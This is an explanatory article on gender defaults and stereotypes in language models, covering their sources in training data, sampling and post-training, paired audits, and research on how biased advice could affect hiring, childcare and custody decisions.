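# Gender stereotypes in language models and how they reach people's decisions

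## What a gender default is and how it could affect a decision

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. People ask them how to negotiate a salary or get through a week with small children, and the answers often contain assumptions about gender that the user never stated. A model may assume that an unnamed nurse is a woman, or advise a woman to seek flexible hours and an equally qualified man to seek company shares. These assumptions exist, but how often they influence readers is much less certain. Some of the measured effects disadvantage women, some disadvantage men, and some models show none.

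A language model writes by continuing a text. Jacqueline Rowe of the University of Edinburgh explains in GENDER.ED's *Gendered by Design* that developers train it on books, webpages and conversations to predict which words should follow a given string. Starting from the user's text (the prompt), the model repeatedly adds a likely next word or part of a word until the answer is complete. Every prompt leaves things out. Someone might ask for a story about a surgeon without giving the surgeon's gender, but the story will need a pronoun within a sentence or two. The model can write "they" or ask the user; otherwise it fills the gap with whatever its training made likely. Such gaps are harder to notice in advice. A plan for a working parent's week has to specify who collects the child, whether or not the parent mentioned it.

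A *gender default* is the gender, or the gender-typical role or preference, that a model assumes when the prompt does not specify it. "Assumes" here describes a pattern in the model's output, not a belief. A *gender cue* is anything in the prompt that signals gender, either explicitly, such as "I am a woman", or implicitly, such as a first name or a pronoun. Even when a cue settles the gender, a model can still assume the role. For example, it can assume that a user who signs as Emma has children or wants shorter hours, though she has said neither. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) reports this pattern in advice on job negotiations. The models gave women and men different priorities, even though the prompts contained nothing about family or preferences.

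A stereotype is usually defined as a fixed, overgeneralised belief about a group. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) find this definition too loose to measure in a model's output. They look for text that presents a group's members as similar to one another and different from other people, and that treats the trait as a mark of genuine membership. Praise can also meet this definition, so "Women are natural carers" is a stereotype even when it is meant kindly.

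Psychologists also separate descriptive stereotypes, about how people are ("mothers usually stay home with a sick child"), from prescriptive ones, about how people should be ("a mother ought to stay home"). Sczesny, Nater and colleagues (2025) call prescriptive stereotypes gender rules. People who break a gender rule meet disapproval as well as surprise, and telling others more about themselves may not prevent the disapproval. When a language model gives advice, it can turn a pattern in who stays home into a suggestion about who should.

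### Where the stereotypes come from

Much gender stereotyping associates men with achievement and independence (*agentic* traits, such as ambition and competitiveness) and women with warmth and care (*communal* traits). These stereotypes match a traditional division of labour in which men earn the income (the *breadwinner* role) and women look after the family (the *caregiver* role).

According to the psychologist Alice Eagly's social role theory, the match arises because people infer the traits from the roles. In *Gender Stereotypes Stem from the Distribution of Women to Men* (1984), Eagly and Steffen proposed that observers more often see women in homemaking roles and lower-status jobs, and conclude that women are selfless and less assertive. Wood and Eagly (2012) add that childbearing, nursing and men's size and strength constrain the division of labour, though it varies a good deal between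 cultures. In their account, people infer traits from the resulting behaviour and often regard them as inherent in women and men. This mistake is easy to make because jobs require certain behaviour, so anyone who looks after a toddler all day will look caring.

If the theory is right, stereotypes should vary with roles, and to some extent they do. Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026) describes a study by Christa Nater, Eagly and colleagues that compared a 1995 Gallup poll of 22 nations with a 2023 survey of 40. In every nation and in both years, respondents saw men as the more agentic sex and women as the more communal one. The communal stereotype was stronger where women were more concentrated in communal work such as teaching. As women's share of degrees rose, people came to see the sexes as equally competent. Comparisons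 between countries cannot prove that roles cause beliefs, but the theory does predict this kind of change in beliefs about competence.

"Gender stereotypes are not fiction," Eagly says of the result. Some of a model's defaults also match a real average, so they can't all be dismissed as errors. Treating a person according to their group's average, instead of information about them, is *statistical discrimination*, and it can produce a wrong guess about the person even when the average is accurate.

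### What it costs to be taken for the caregiver

Schools also have a caregiver default. For *Who You Gonna Call?*, Buzard, Gee and Stoddard (2025) emailed 80,071 American school principals between May and August 2022, posing as a two-parent household and asking for a call to one of the parents. Equal numbers of emails came from mothers and fathers. Schools were 1.4 times as likely to contact the mother as the father. A signal that the father was available changed this pattern substantially, so at least some schools were relying on the default because they lacked information about the parents.

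A phone call is a small burden, but the same assumption does more harm when an employer makes it. The best-known measurement of this harm comes from Correll, Benard and Paik (2007), in *Getting a Job*. They told 192 American undergraduates that a communications company wanted their views on candidates for a marketing post paying $135,000 to $180,000. Each student read two files of equal quality, for fictitious applicants of the same sex and race. One applicant's résumé listed work for a parent-teacher association, and a memo in the file named two children. The other applicant raised funds for a neighbourhood association, and the memo mentioned only a spouse. The researchers varied which file contained the parental details, so that a small difference in résumé quality could not explain the result. They dropped four students who had become suspicious, leaving 188.

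| Students' average judgement | Mothers | Other women | Fathers | Other men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence (scale of 1 to 7) | 5.19 | 5.75 | 5.51 | 5.44 |
| More committed than this share of colleagues | 67% | 79% | 79% | 74% |
| Days late or leaving early tolerated per month | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Recommended starting salary | $137,000 | $148,000 | $150,000 | $144,000 |
| Recommended for hire | 47% | 84% | 73% | 62% |

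A line about having two children lowered the salary students recommended for a woman by $11,000 and nearly halved her chance of being recommended for hiring, but it raised the salary they recommended for a man. Assumptions about mothers' competence and commitment explained part of the penalty. When Correll and colleagues controlled for ratings of these traits, the effect of motherhood shrank by 46% for salary and 42% for hiring. They could only speculate about the rest. Some students may have held the prescriptive stereotype that even an able mother should be at home.

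To test hiring decisions as well as undergraduates' judgments, the researchers also sent 1,276 applications to 638 real employers over 18 months. Mothers got callbacks from 10 of 320 jobs (3.1%), while women without children got callbacks from 21 of the same 320 (6.6%). These counts are small, and the often-quoted two-to-one ratio rests on a difference of 11 callbacks. Fathers did somewhat better than other men, but the difference was not statistically significant.

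Researchers disagree about how large the motherhood penalty is today. According to the European project Paths2Include (2025), most experiments find a penalty, but the evidence comes mainly from the United States, results in Europe are mixed, and one meta-analysis found a relatively small effect. UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *The motherhood penalty might be fading* describes experiments by Christopher Petsko and colleagues in which roughly 5,000 American adults rated both mothers and fathers as more competent than non-parents. Petsko's team does not conclude that the penalty has gone, since quick ratings of a profile miss much of what happens in a career. Recruiters still seem to hold the assumption behind the penalty, at least in Flanders. The 452 recruiters surveyed in El Haj's *What explains the motherhood penalty in hiring?* (2025) expected mothers to be less flexible and more often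 absent, but mostly did not expect this of fathers.

*Is there (gendered) discrimination against parents in the hiring process?*, a meta-analysis of 23 studies and 65,440 job applications in 11 countries, may offer the most telling result for gender defaults. It attributes this discrimination mainly to children that employers expect applicants to have, rather than children they already have, and finds that it falls almost exclusively on women. An employer who marks a woman down for children she might have is using an assumption in place of missing information, much as a model does.

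The same default can disadvantage a man, for example by reducing a father's time with his child. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) gave models a Czech custody case in which one parent had a risk factor such as clinical depression or a planned move. Some versions named the parents Adam and Eve, and others gave them no gender. Across all the models, Eve received more parenting time than Adam for nearly every risk factor, with intravenous drug use the notable exception.

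### Harm by portrayal and harm by allocation

Lost pay and lost parenting time are *allocative harms*, in which a group receives less of something, such as money, jobs or care. *Representational harm* comes from how a group is portrayed, whether or not anyone loses anything else. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) credits the distinction to Solon Barocas and colleagues. A faulty system can cause both kinds of harm. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) gives the example of a program that has learned stereotypes about who has technical expertise. The program reinforces those stereotypes, and if it also misclassifies female computer scientists as teachers, it can exclude them from university hiring.

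Representational harm needs different evidence from a loss of money or time. Corvi and colleagues argue that representational harm occurs when an output further cements a harmful social hierarchy, and that this happens as soon as the model generates the text. Readers' beliefs may change then or later. On that view, a stereotyped reply does harm even if its only reader dismisses it. Even if one accepts this, the text alone cannot show whether anyone ends up with less money or time.

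### Four steps from a default to an outcome

A default causes allocative harm through advice only if the model has the default, its answer differs by gender, a person relies on that answer, and someone's outcome changes as a result.

Suppose a parent gives a model this prompt: "Our four-year-old has a fever and can't go to nursery. My partner and I both work full time, and I have a client presentation at eleven. Plan our day and draft a message to my manager." The prompt doesn't give the writer's gender. If the reply keeps the writer at home and mentions "your husband's meetings", the model has most likely treated the writer as a woman, and it has made her the caregiver. One such reply could be chance, because the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Evidence for the first step would be a count, over many runs, of how often the partner becomes a husband or a wife and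 which parent stays with the child.

The same request could be signed by Laura in one version and David in another, with every other word unchanged. Laura's draft might ask the manager for the day off, while David's might say he will be online from ten, once his wife has rearranged her morning. In a *paired audit*, a researcher sends a model the same prompt twice, changing only the gender cue, and compares the answers. GENDER.ED gives the example of two loan applications that are identical except for the applicant's gender. As with the résumés with and without children, if nothing else differs, a consistent gap over many runs must come from the cue. Born and colleagues ran 86,000 queries in all. A version with no gender, like the one in the Czech custody audit, adds a baseline, so the researcher can see whether the cue changed Laura's answer, David's, or both. An audit cannot show which answer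 was better, so it leaves open whether both parents should have received David's draft or Laura's.

The draft can affect Laura's decision only if she uses it. *Uptake* is the degree to which a person's own text, belief or decision moves towards what the model suggested. Querying a model can't measure uptake. That requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to see different drafts or no draft. The group without a draft is needed because many mothers would have stayed home anyway. KFF's *Workplace Benefits and Family Health Care Responsibilities*, which reports a 2022 American survey, found that 56% of working mothers said they were the ones who usually looked after a child too sick for school, compared with 19% of working fathers. Another 24% of the mothers said they shared the job equally with a partner. A draft that keeps Laura at home changes little in a household where the mother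 usually does so already. It is more likely to change the decision where the couple shares the job and might have chosen either parent.

The last step is from the decision to its outcome. Laura misses the presentation, and perhaps a colleague keeps the client. Her manager may also judge her absence more harshly than he would judge David's. Yavorsky, Qian and Glauber (2025), in *Workplace Productivity*, gave 975 American managers descriptions of parents whose output had changed because of childcare problems outside their control. When output fell, the managers cut recommended rewards more for mothers than for fathers, mainly because male managers gave fathers the benefit of the doubt. This makes the last step plausible, though these were recommendations in a survey and nobody's pay changed. Direct evidence would require following real users of these systems and recording what happened to their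 hours and pay. The person who loses out may not be the user. If David follows his plan, his wife has to rearrange her morning because of a conversation she never saw.

Some invented numbers show how the steps combine. Suppose the model drafts a request for the whole day off in 60 of 100 runs for mothers and 40 of 100 for fathers, a gap of 20. Suppose also that one parent in four does what the draft proposes, while the rest do what they had already planned. Then five more mothers in every hundred take the day off than if the model had answered them as it answers fathers. If one in ten of those absences harms the mother at work, the model's default has harmed one mother in two hundred. If the gap or either of the two rates were zero, there would be no such harm. Born and colleagues argue that even subtle steering may add up when it recurs across millions of conversations. That is right as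 arithmetic, but their audits measure only the first of the three numbers, and they say themselves that the downstream effects still need behavioural and longitudinal evidence.

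## Where the defaults come from in training

Developers train a chatbot in two main stages. *Pre-training* teaches the model to predict the next word of a text, and *post-training* teaches it to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. When someone uses the finished model, a program chooses each word of the answer from the many words to which the model assigns some probability. A gender default can arise, grow or become hidden at any of these points.

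### What the training text contains

Someone who reads that Joe boiled water for his tea in a "balak" can guess that a balak is a kettle. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) use this example in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* to explain how a program learns what a word means from the words around it. The program picks up associations with women and men in the same way.

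Researchers first measured these associations in word embeddings, a simpler technology that came before chatbots. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar surroundings get similar lists. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used embeddings built from 840 billion words of web text. For eight male and eight female first names, they calculated how much closer each name was to career words than to family words:

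$$s(\text{name}) = \text{average similarity to career words} - \text{average similarity to family words}$$

The researchers then subtracted the average score of the female names from that of the male names and divided the result by the standard deviation of all the scores. The resulting effect size was 1.81, where 0.8 counts as large. Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* reports that female names were closer to words such as "parents" and "wedding", and male names to "professional" and "salary".

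Some of the gender associations in the embeddings were accurate. Caliskan and colleagues also measured how strongly the embeddings associated 50 occupation words with women, and compared the scores with women's share of those jobs in the United States in 2015. The correlation was 0.90, which shows that the embeddings put the occupations in roughly the right order, but they could still have exaggerated the differences between them. The researchers note that the embedding method substantially amplifies the signal in raw word counts.

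Bailey and colleagues compared 30 gender-neutral words for people, such as "person" and "humanity", with words for men and words for women in embeddings from more than 630 billion words of web text. The gender-neutral words were closer to the words for men, with a medium effect size of 0.465. Words for women were closer to personality traits that raters considered typical of women than to traits they considered typical of men, while words for men were about equally close to both.

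A model that absorbed both patterns would tend to assume a person of unspecified gender is a man, and to give a person stereotypically feminine traits once the prompt identified her as a woman. This is only a prediction about chatbots, because embeddings don't generate text. The associations also depend on which text developers collect. Jones, Amin and colleagues found in *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time* that such associations weakened in English books between 1800 and 2000.

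### A stereotype that the census contradicts

Measuring how much an association distorts reality is hard when nobody knows the true value. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, avoided this problem by studying age. The US census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, but in the about 1.4 million pictures and videos they analysed from sites such as YouTube, Wikipedia and Google Images, the women were consistently younger than the men.

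For some of the images, the researchers relied on people's guesses about age. For celebrities, they used birth dates and dated photographs, and the women were again younger, by 6.5 years on the film site IMDb. In the sales, service and production industries, women were older than men in the census, but men were older in Google Images. This comparison covers only broad industries because the census figures do not give age by gender for single occupations.

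The same association appeared in language models. Guilbeault and colleagues placed 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", on two scales, one from female to male and one from young to old. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, the two scales had a correlation of 0.87, so the more male a category was, the older it tended to be. Eight other models showed similar patterns.

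The researchers tested whether the association affected a chatbot's writing by asking GPT-4o mini, a model behind ChatGPT in 2024, for 34,560 résumés. The prompts covered 54 occupations and used 16 female and 16 male names. The invented applicants with female names were on average 1.6 years younger than those with male names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. Résumés written without a name fell in between, so both female and male names shifted the results.

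GPT-4o mini then scored the résumés. It rated older applicants higher, and older men highest, but it rated young women above young men. The same association could therefore disadvantage both older women and young men.

The team also ran an experiment on people, using image search rather than a language model, and found that the pictures shifted beliefs slightly. Of 459 Americans, some searched Google for pictures of occupations and the rest searched for unrelated things such as apples. Those who had just chosen a picture of a woman estimated the average age of people in that occupation at 1.75 years lower than the control group did. Those who had chosen a picture of a man estimated it at 0.64 years higher.

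### How choosing likely words exaggerates a lean

After pre-training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The reader sees only the word that the program picks, and the way it picks can turn a moderate bias in those probabilities into a strong one in the text.

Suppose a model is writing a story about a nurse and has reached the first pronoun. It gives "she" a probability of 0.7 and "he" a probability of 0.3. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out "they" for simplicity.) If the program always takes the likelier word, every nurse in every story is a woman. Most chatbots draw at random instead, using a setting called *temperature* that controls how strongly the draw favours likely words. At temperature $T$, the chance of choosing word $i$ is

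$$P_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

where $p_i$ is the model's own probability for that word and the sum runs over all the candidate words. At temperature 1, the formula leaves the probabilities as they are. At 0.5 it squares them before rescaling, so the chance of "she" is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84.5%. The next table applies the formula to weaker and stronger leans as well.

| Model's probability for "she" | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.5 | Always the likelier word |
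|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 55% | 57% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 77% | 84.5% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

Even a perfectly accurate model can therefore produce a distorted set of stories. If 70% of nurses were women and the model had learned exactly that, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would still cut the share of men among the nurses in its stories from 30% to about 15%. The same arithmetic applies to any detail the model has to fill in, including the sex of a bear in a bedtime story.

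The first choice also affects later ones. Once the model has written "she", that word becomes part of the text it continues, so whatever it associates with women becomes more likely in the next sentence.

Temperature doesn't fully explain the gap. Guilbeault and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for their résumés, and their results held when they changed it. A gap that persists at different temperatures must already exist in the model's probabilities.

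### How post-training can hide an association

In one common form of post-training, people grade the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to make answers like the well-graded ones more likely. Because the grades depend on what the model writes, it can get good grades by avoiding gendered words in the situations graders check, while the associations from pre-training remain and affect its answers elsewhere.

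Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, looked for such hidden associations in four models that answer questions about images. They generated pictures of faceless or obscured figures at work in 15 occupations, and a person checked that no picture showed the figure's gender. When the researchers asked what the figure was doing, three of the models almost always wrote "the person". The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes specified a gender, usually male.

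The researchers then asked the models to guess whether the figure was male or female, and the neutrality disappeared.

| Occupation | Women's share of US workers | "Male" guesses, lowest to highest of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 58–88% |
| Librarian | 85% | 52–78% |
| Cleaner | 86% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72–97% |
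| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40–73% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12–40% |

Job stereotypes alone can't explain these answers, because all four models guessed "male" more often for hairdressers than for pilots. The pattern looks more like the one Bailey and colleagues found in web text, where a person is assumed to be a man unless something indicates otherwise. Marin-Llobet and colleagues consider that explanation but leave the cause open.

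They also looked inside the models. A model processes an image through a series of layers, each of which recalculates the numbers that represent every small patch of the image. At each layer, the researchers checked whether those numbers were closer to female words, such as "mother", or to male ones. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the numbers were closer to female words in the middle layers. That association faded or reversed before the model answered, whereas associations with male words lasted to the end.

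In one model, Qwen2-VL, researchers removed a single gender-related component from a middle layer, and "female" guesses for nurses fell from 65% to 30%. This suggests that the model's internal gender bias affects its answers. The researchers tested only 20 images per occupation, but the drop is large.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared Qwen2-VL before and after post-training and found that the female lean faded in both versions, though less in the earlier one. In this model, at least, pre-training created the pattern and post-training strengthened it. They compared the model's internal leans, not its written answers, so the claim that post-training taught it to write "the person" remains an inference.

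The result may not carry over to text. When the researchers gave Qwen2-VL the names of occupations without pictures, the association of nurses, florists and librarians with women grew stronger towards the final layers. All four models were also small by current standards.

### Which concept of gender remains

A model can avoid insults about women without changing what it has learned about gender. In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), at the University of Oxford, tested what 16 models had learned about gender. They gave the models sentence openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and recorded the probability of endings such as "a man", "a woman" and "nonbinary".

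Every model always gave its highest probability to "a man" or "a woman". Mixtral, one of the largest, rated "genderqueer" and "genderfluid" as less likely endings than a typical word from a list of unrelated nouns such as "windscreen". Larger models tied gender to sex characteristics more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between model size and the strength of the link. Some of that link reflects a real average, since most people with high testosterone are men, but the models were wrong to treat the exceptions as less plausible than unrelated nouns.

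The models also associated transgender and gender-diverse people more with mental illness than with physical illness. GPT-2 and RoBERTa leaned towards mental illness when the sentence mentioned a woman, but T5, Llama and Mixtral did not.

In a plain-language account, *Do language models have an issue with gender?*, Hafner concludes that developers' fixes "remain surface-level". The experiments only partly support this. The team tested 16 pre-trained models and did not compare any of them with a post-trained version, so the results show what pre-training puts into a model but not how much of it survives post-training.

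Hafner and colleagues cite more direct evidence about race from Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, who found that such fixes can reduce openly racist stereotypes while making prejudice against a dialect worse. If gender works similarly, a model could respond carefully to "I am a woman" and still stereotype someone based on a first name or writing style. Hafner and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that post-training might reinforce a default if the graders share it.

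### When a correction creates a new asymmetry

Post-training can also push a model past the balance its developers wanted, which is known as *overcorrection*. Suppose that before post-training a model makes 20% of its firefighters and 90% of its nurses women. Graders reward stories about female firefighters, and that share rises to 60%. If nobody rewards stories about male nurses, the nurses stay at 90%. The firefighters are now close to balanced, but the nurses are as unbalanced as before, and across the two jobs the share of women has gone from 55% to 75%. (These numbers, too, are invented.)

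Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, found an asymmetry of this kind in three OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced. They wrote 20 pairs of sentences in the style of schoolchildren, spelling mistakes included. In most pairs, one sentence contained a feminine stereotype, such as wanting to be a nurse, and the other a masculine one, such as wanting to be a firefighter. The researchers asked each model to imagine who wrote each sentence and give the writer's name, age and gender, and they repeated every request ten times.

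Each model's score measures how far its answers departed from the stereotype, from 0 (always the stereotypical gender) to 1 (always the opposite). For feminine sentences, all three models scored close to 0. For masculine sentences, GPT-3.5 scored 0.535, GPT-4 0.312 and GPT-4o 0.250, so the gap between the two kinds of sentence shrank in the later models but did not disappear. GPT-3.5 attributed the sentence about wanting to be a firefighter to a girl all ten times, while GPT-4o attributed it to a boy every time.

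One of GPT-3.5's errors is hard to explain by any stereotype. A child wrote that the teacher had asked the class to draw themselves, "so I drawed a boy", and the model attributed the text to a girl nine times out of ten. When the researchers asked the model why, five of its nine explanations mentioned diversity.

Fulgu and Capraro infer that post-training caused the asymmetry, because raw web text seemed unlikely to produce it and the models mentioned diversity when explaining their answers. Both arguments are weak evidence. A model's explanation of its answer is also generated text and may not describe what produced the answer. The experiment also had no baseline of sentences without a gender cue. If the models tended to imagine girls when asked about a schoolchild's writing, they would attribute feminine sentences almost always to girls and masculine ones to a mix of girls and boys, much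 as Fulgu and Capraro found. Overcorrection explains the drawing of a boy better than this alternative does, but the experiment can't rule the alternative out.

In their second set of experiments, Fulgu and Capraro asked GPT-4 to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable various acts would be to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Harassing a woman got the lowest rating in all 50 runs. Harassing a man averaged 3.34, close to the 3.61 for sacrificing a person's life. The gap was similar for abuse, but the victim's gender made little difference for torture. Fulgu and Capraro had predicted this contrast because they expected post-training to concentrate on harms prominent in debates about gender equality. When they asked GPT-4 directly to rank the acts by severity, the gender gap disappeared.

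The prediction about torture makes the post-training explanation more plausible, but it isn't a test of post-training. In Dolan's *Efforts to make AI inclusive accidentally create bizarre new gender biases* (2026), Capraro warns against assuming that today's models behave exactly the same.

### What outside audits cannot show about the cause

A paired audit of a commercial chatbot can show that a gender cue changes the answer, but not which stage of training is responsible, because the auditor sees only the finished product. The company may also have added hidden instructions or filters that affect the answer.

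To identify the effect of post-training, researchers need to give the same prompts to the same model before and after it. Marin-Llobet and colleagues could do this because the developers of Qwen2-VL had released both versions, and other researchers have made the same kind of comparison for judgements of blame. The comparison is still awkward, since a model without post-training often continues a question instead of answering it. Isolating the effect of the training text is harder. Researchers would have to train two models on collections of text that differ only in how they portray women and men, which is expensive even for a small model.

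The age gap of 1.6 years in GPT-4o mini's résumés fits the distortion that Guilbeault and colleagues found online, so the model may have learned it from text. Graders who expected female applicants to be younger could also have rewarded it, or post-training could have reduced a gap that was once larger. OpenAI could check by running the same prompts on the version of the model from before post-training, but outside researchers can't because the company has not released it.

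## What models assume when gender is not stated

When a prompt doesn't state a person's gender, models make nearly everyone a woman in some tests and write mostly about men in others. At least one model does both.

### Early tests with doctors and nurses

In the sentence "A doctor phoned a nurse because she was late for work", English grammar allows "she" to be either the doctor or the nurse. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) gave four language models released that year sentences like this and asked questions such as "Who was late?" They wrote 15 sentences, each pairing a job that people associate with men and a job that people associate with women, and made four versions of each by swapping the jobs and swapping "she" for "he".

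They needed all four because a model could have an innocent reason for any single answer. It might assume that nurses are late more often than doctors, or that a pronoun refers to whoever the sentence names first. Each rule produces its own pattern of answers:

| Sentence | Nurses are late more often | Pronoun means the first person named | Pronoun follows the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late | Nurse | Doctor | Nurse |
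| The nurse phoned the doctor because she was late | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse |
| The doctor phoned the nurse because he was late | Nurse | Doctor | Doctor |
| The nurse phoned the doctor because he was late | Nurse | Nurse | Doctor |

The models' answers depended on the pronoun, which only the stereotype can explain. The models were 6.8 times more likely to pick the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to pick the stereotypically male job when it was "he". Only 5% of their answers mentioned that the sentence was ambiguous.

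The models could override the stereotype when names indicated gender. After the researchers added names ("Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse"), the models matched the pronoun to the right person at least 97% of the time. Without names, some of their explanations were far-fetched. No system ever invented a wife, but one that was asked about a film director and a fashion model suggested that "he" might be the fashion model's husband, whom the sentence never mentions.

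*Challenging Systematic Prejudices* (2024), by IRCAI, a research centre under UNESCO's auspices, examined the opposite inference, from a person's gender to their role. It covered GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which newer models have long since replaced. One of the three described women in domestic roles four times as often as men, according to Workplace Insight's *UNESCO study reveals evidence of regressive stereotypes in LLMs* (2024).

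Models can also default to a gender where no stereotype seems to apply. AIhub's *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (2024) describes how Catarina Belém and colleagues tested 28 models on sentences whose words have almost no statistical link to either gender in the training text. Most of the models were much more likely to write "We appreciate that he's here" than the same sentence with "she". For a sentence about planning adventurous vacations every year, they were more likely to use "she".

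### More women, in the same order

When models write stories about people at work, they now tend to make the characters women. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *From Structured Prompts to Open Narratives*, asked six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, to open a story about a character with a given job and a full name. They repeated the request 75 times for each of 100 jobs and inferred the character's gender from the name. At least 80% of the characters were women in 58 jobs, and at least 80% were men in only five. For every model, the median job had fewer than 20% male characters, whereas the median job in the US workforce is 47% male.

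The models' rankings of jobs from most female to most male still followed stereotypes. Chen and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of jobs and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was between 0.63 and 0.73 when they compared the models' rankings with people's ratings of how masculine each job seems, and between 0.55 and 0.66 when they compared them with labour statistics.

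A general push towards female characters can leave the order of jobs by share of women unchanged. In an invented example, a model has learned that 5% of roofers, 40% of lawyers and 87% of nurses are women, and post-training then multiplies the odds of a female character by nine. The odds for lawyers rise from 40:60 to 360:60, or 86%, while roofers rise to 32% and nurses to 98%. A single story about a female lawyer would not seem stereotyped, but roofers would still be the most male of the three jobs and nurses the most female. Chen and colleagues suspect that developers added such a push to counteract older biases, but they did not test this.

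All six models matched the ratings better than they matched the labour statistics, by 0.04 to 0.09. This margin is small, and some of it may come from the data. The statistics combine some jobs that the ratings separate, such as writers and authors, so they can't rank one above the other. Kotek and colleagues found a similar margin in 2023, but they used the same ratings, which date from 2003. The models' rankings clearly resemble stereotypes, but it is less certain that they resemble stereotypes more than they resemble the workforce.

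### Children's stories and talking animals

When the prompt doesn't mention a job, men come back. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, collected 148,082 simple stories for children from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three sizes of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They counted each story's gendered words, including first names, and calculated a gap:

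$$\text{gap} = \text{male share of gendered words} - \text{female share of gendered words}$$

When prompted only for a story, four of the five models had a gap between 0.39 and 0.47. GPT-4o's gap of 0.43 means about 72% of its gendered words were male. The smallest model used male and female words almost equally, but its stories were the worst of the five.

The researchers then asked for stories that included traits from the psychological literature on stereotypes. Adding one feminine trait, such as empathy, lowered GPT-4o's gap by 0.21, and adding one masculine trait, such as assertiveness, raised it by 0.10. Stories with positive traits tended to include more women, even when psychologists class those traits as masculine. Stories with a single trait still used more male words than female ones, 61% to 39% on average.

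The link between traits and gender was fairly weak. The gap moved in the direction the psychological labels predicted about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The method also counts words across a whole story, so it doesn't show whether the empathetic character was the girl or her brother.

Animals are a harder test because English lets a writer call a bear "he", "she", "it" or simply "the bear". In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models finish a story in which an animal announces that it must go to the river, the farm, the kitchen or the store. They used seven kinds of animal and collected 23,800 stories. For comparison, they used 1,327 endings to the river version from readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism site. The last column of the table below is calculated from the two before it.

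| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
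| Average of the models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |

When an animal's gender was not stated, people made it masculine three times as often as feminine. The models made it masculine about nineteen times as often as feminine, and more than half of their few feminine animals were cats. Even in stories set in a kitchen, 40% had a masculine character and 1.8% a feminine one. The models used "they" for a single animal only twice in all, while people used it in about 3% of their answers (University of Washington, 2026).

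Finkley and colleagues calculate that the models were six times less likely than people to make an animal feminine. That figure compares the models' stories from all four locations with results from people who saw only the river. In the river stories alone, 2.8% of the models' animals were feminine and 31.6% masculine, so a fairer figure is nearly five times. Compared with people, the models wrote about a fifth fewer masculine animals and four-fifths fewer feminine ones. Readers of *The Pudding* aren't a cross-section of the public, but they would have to be very unusual to explain a difference that large.

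### Guessing who is asking

Models can also assume the user's gender. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models 212 questions with no clue about the person asking, such as how to improve a credit score, and told the models to work out the person's gender. Grok-4 and GPT-4.1 mini guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 nearly always declined.

Most models guessed that the person asking a question was male more often than female. GPT-4.1 mini guessed "male" for 157 of 210 questions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed "female" for 82 of 139. Models tended to guess "female" when a question involved caregiving, teaching, hospitality or planning for a household. One model guessed that a question about going on a cruise came from a woman because it associated women with planning ahead.

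The prompt offered only "Male" and "Female" as answers, so the models practically had to guess. When Panda and colleagues told the models to avoid stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" if they had no clear evidence, the guesses almost disappeared. The first results therefore show which gender a model tends to pick when pushed to guess, but they don't show that it makes such guesses in ordinary conversation.

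Panda and colleagues tested whether a guessed gender affects ordinary answers. They compared three models' default replies, given when no gender was stated, with replies written for a man and for a woman. The default reply was slightly closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. For example, when asked about mutual funds, GPT-4.1 mini kept to diversification and professional management in its default and "male" replies, but mentioned life goals in its "female" reply. The researchers conclude that the guessed gender silently influences the answer. However, the differences were very small (at most 0.03 on distances of about 0.9), and the topic of the question could have influenced both the guess and the reply.

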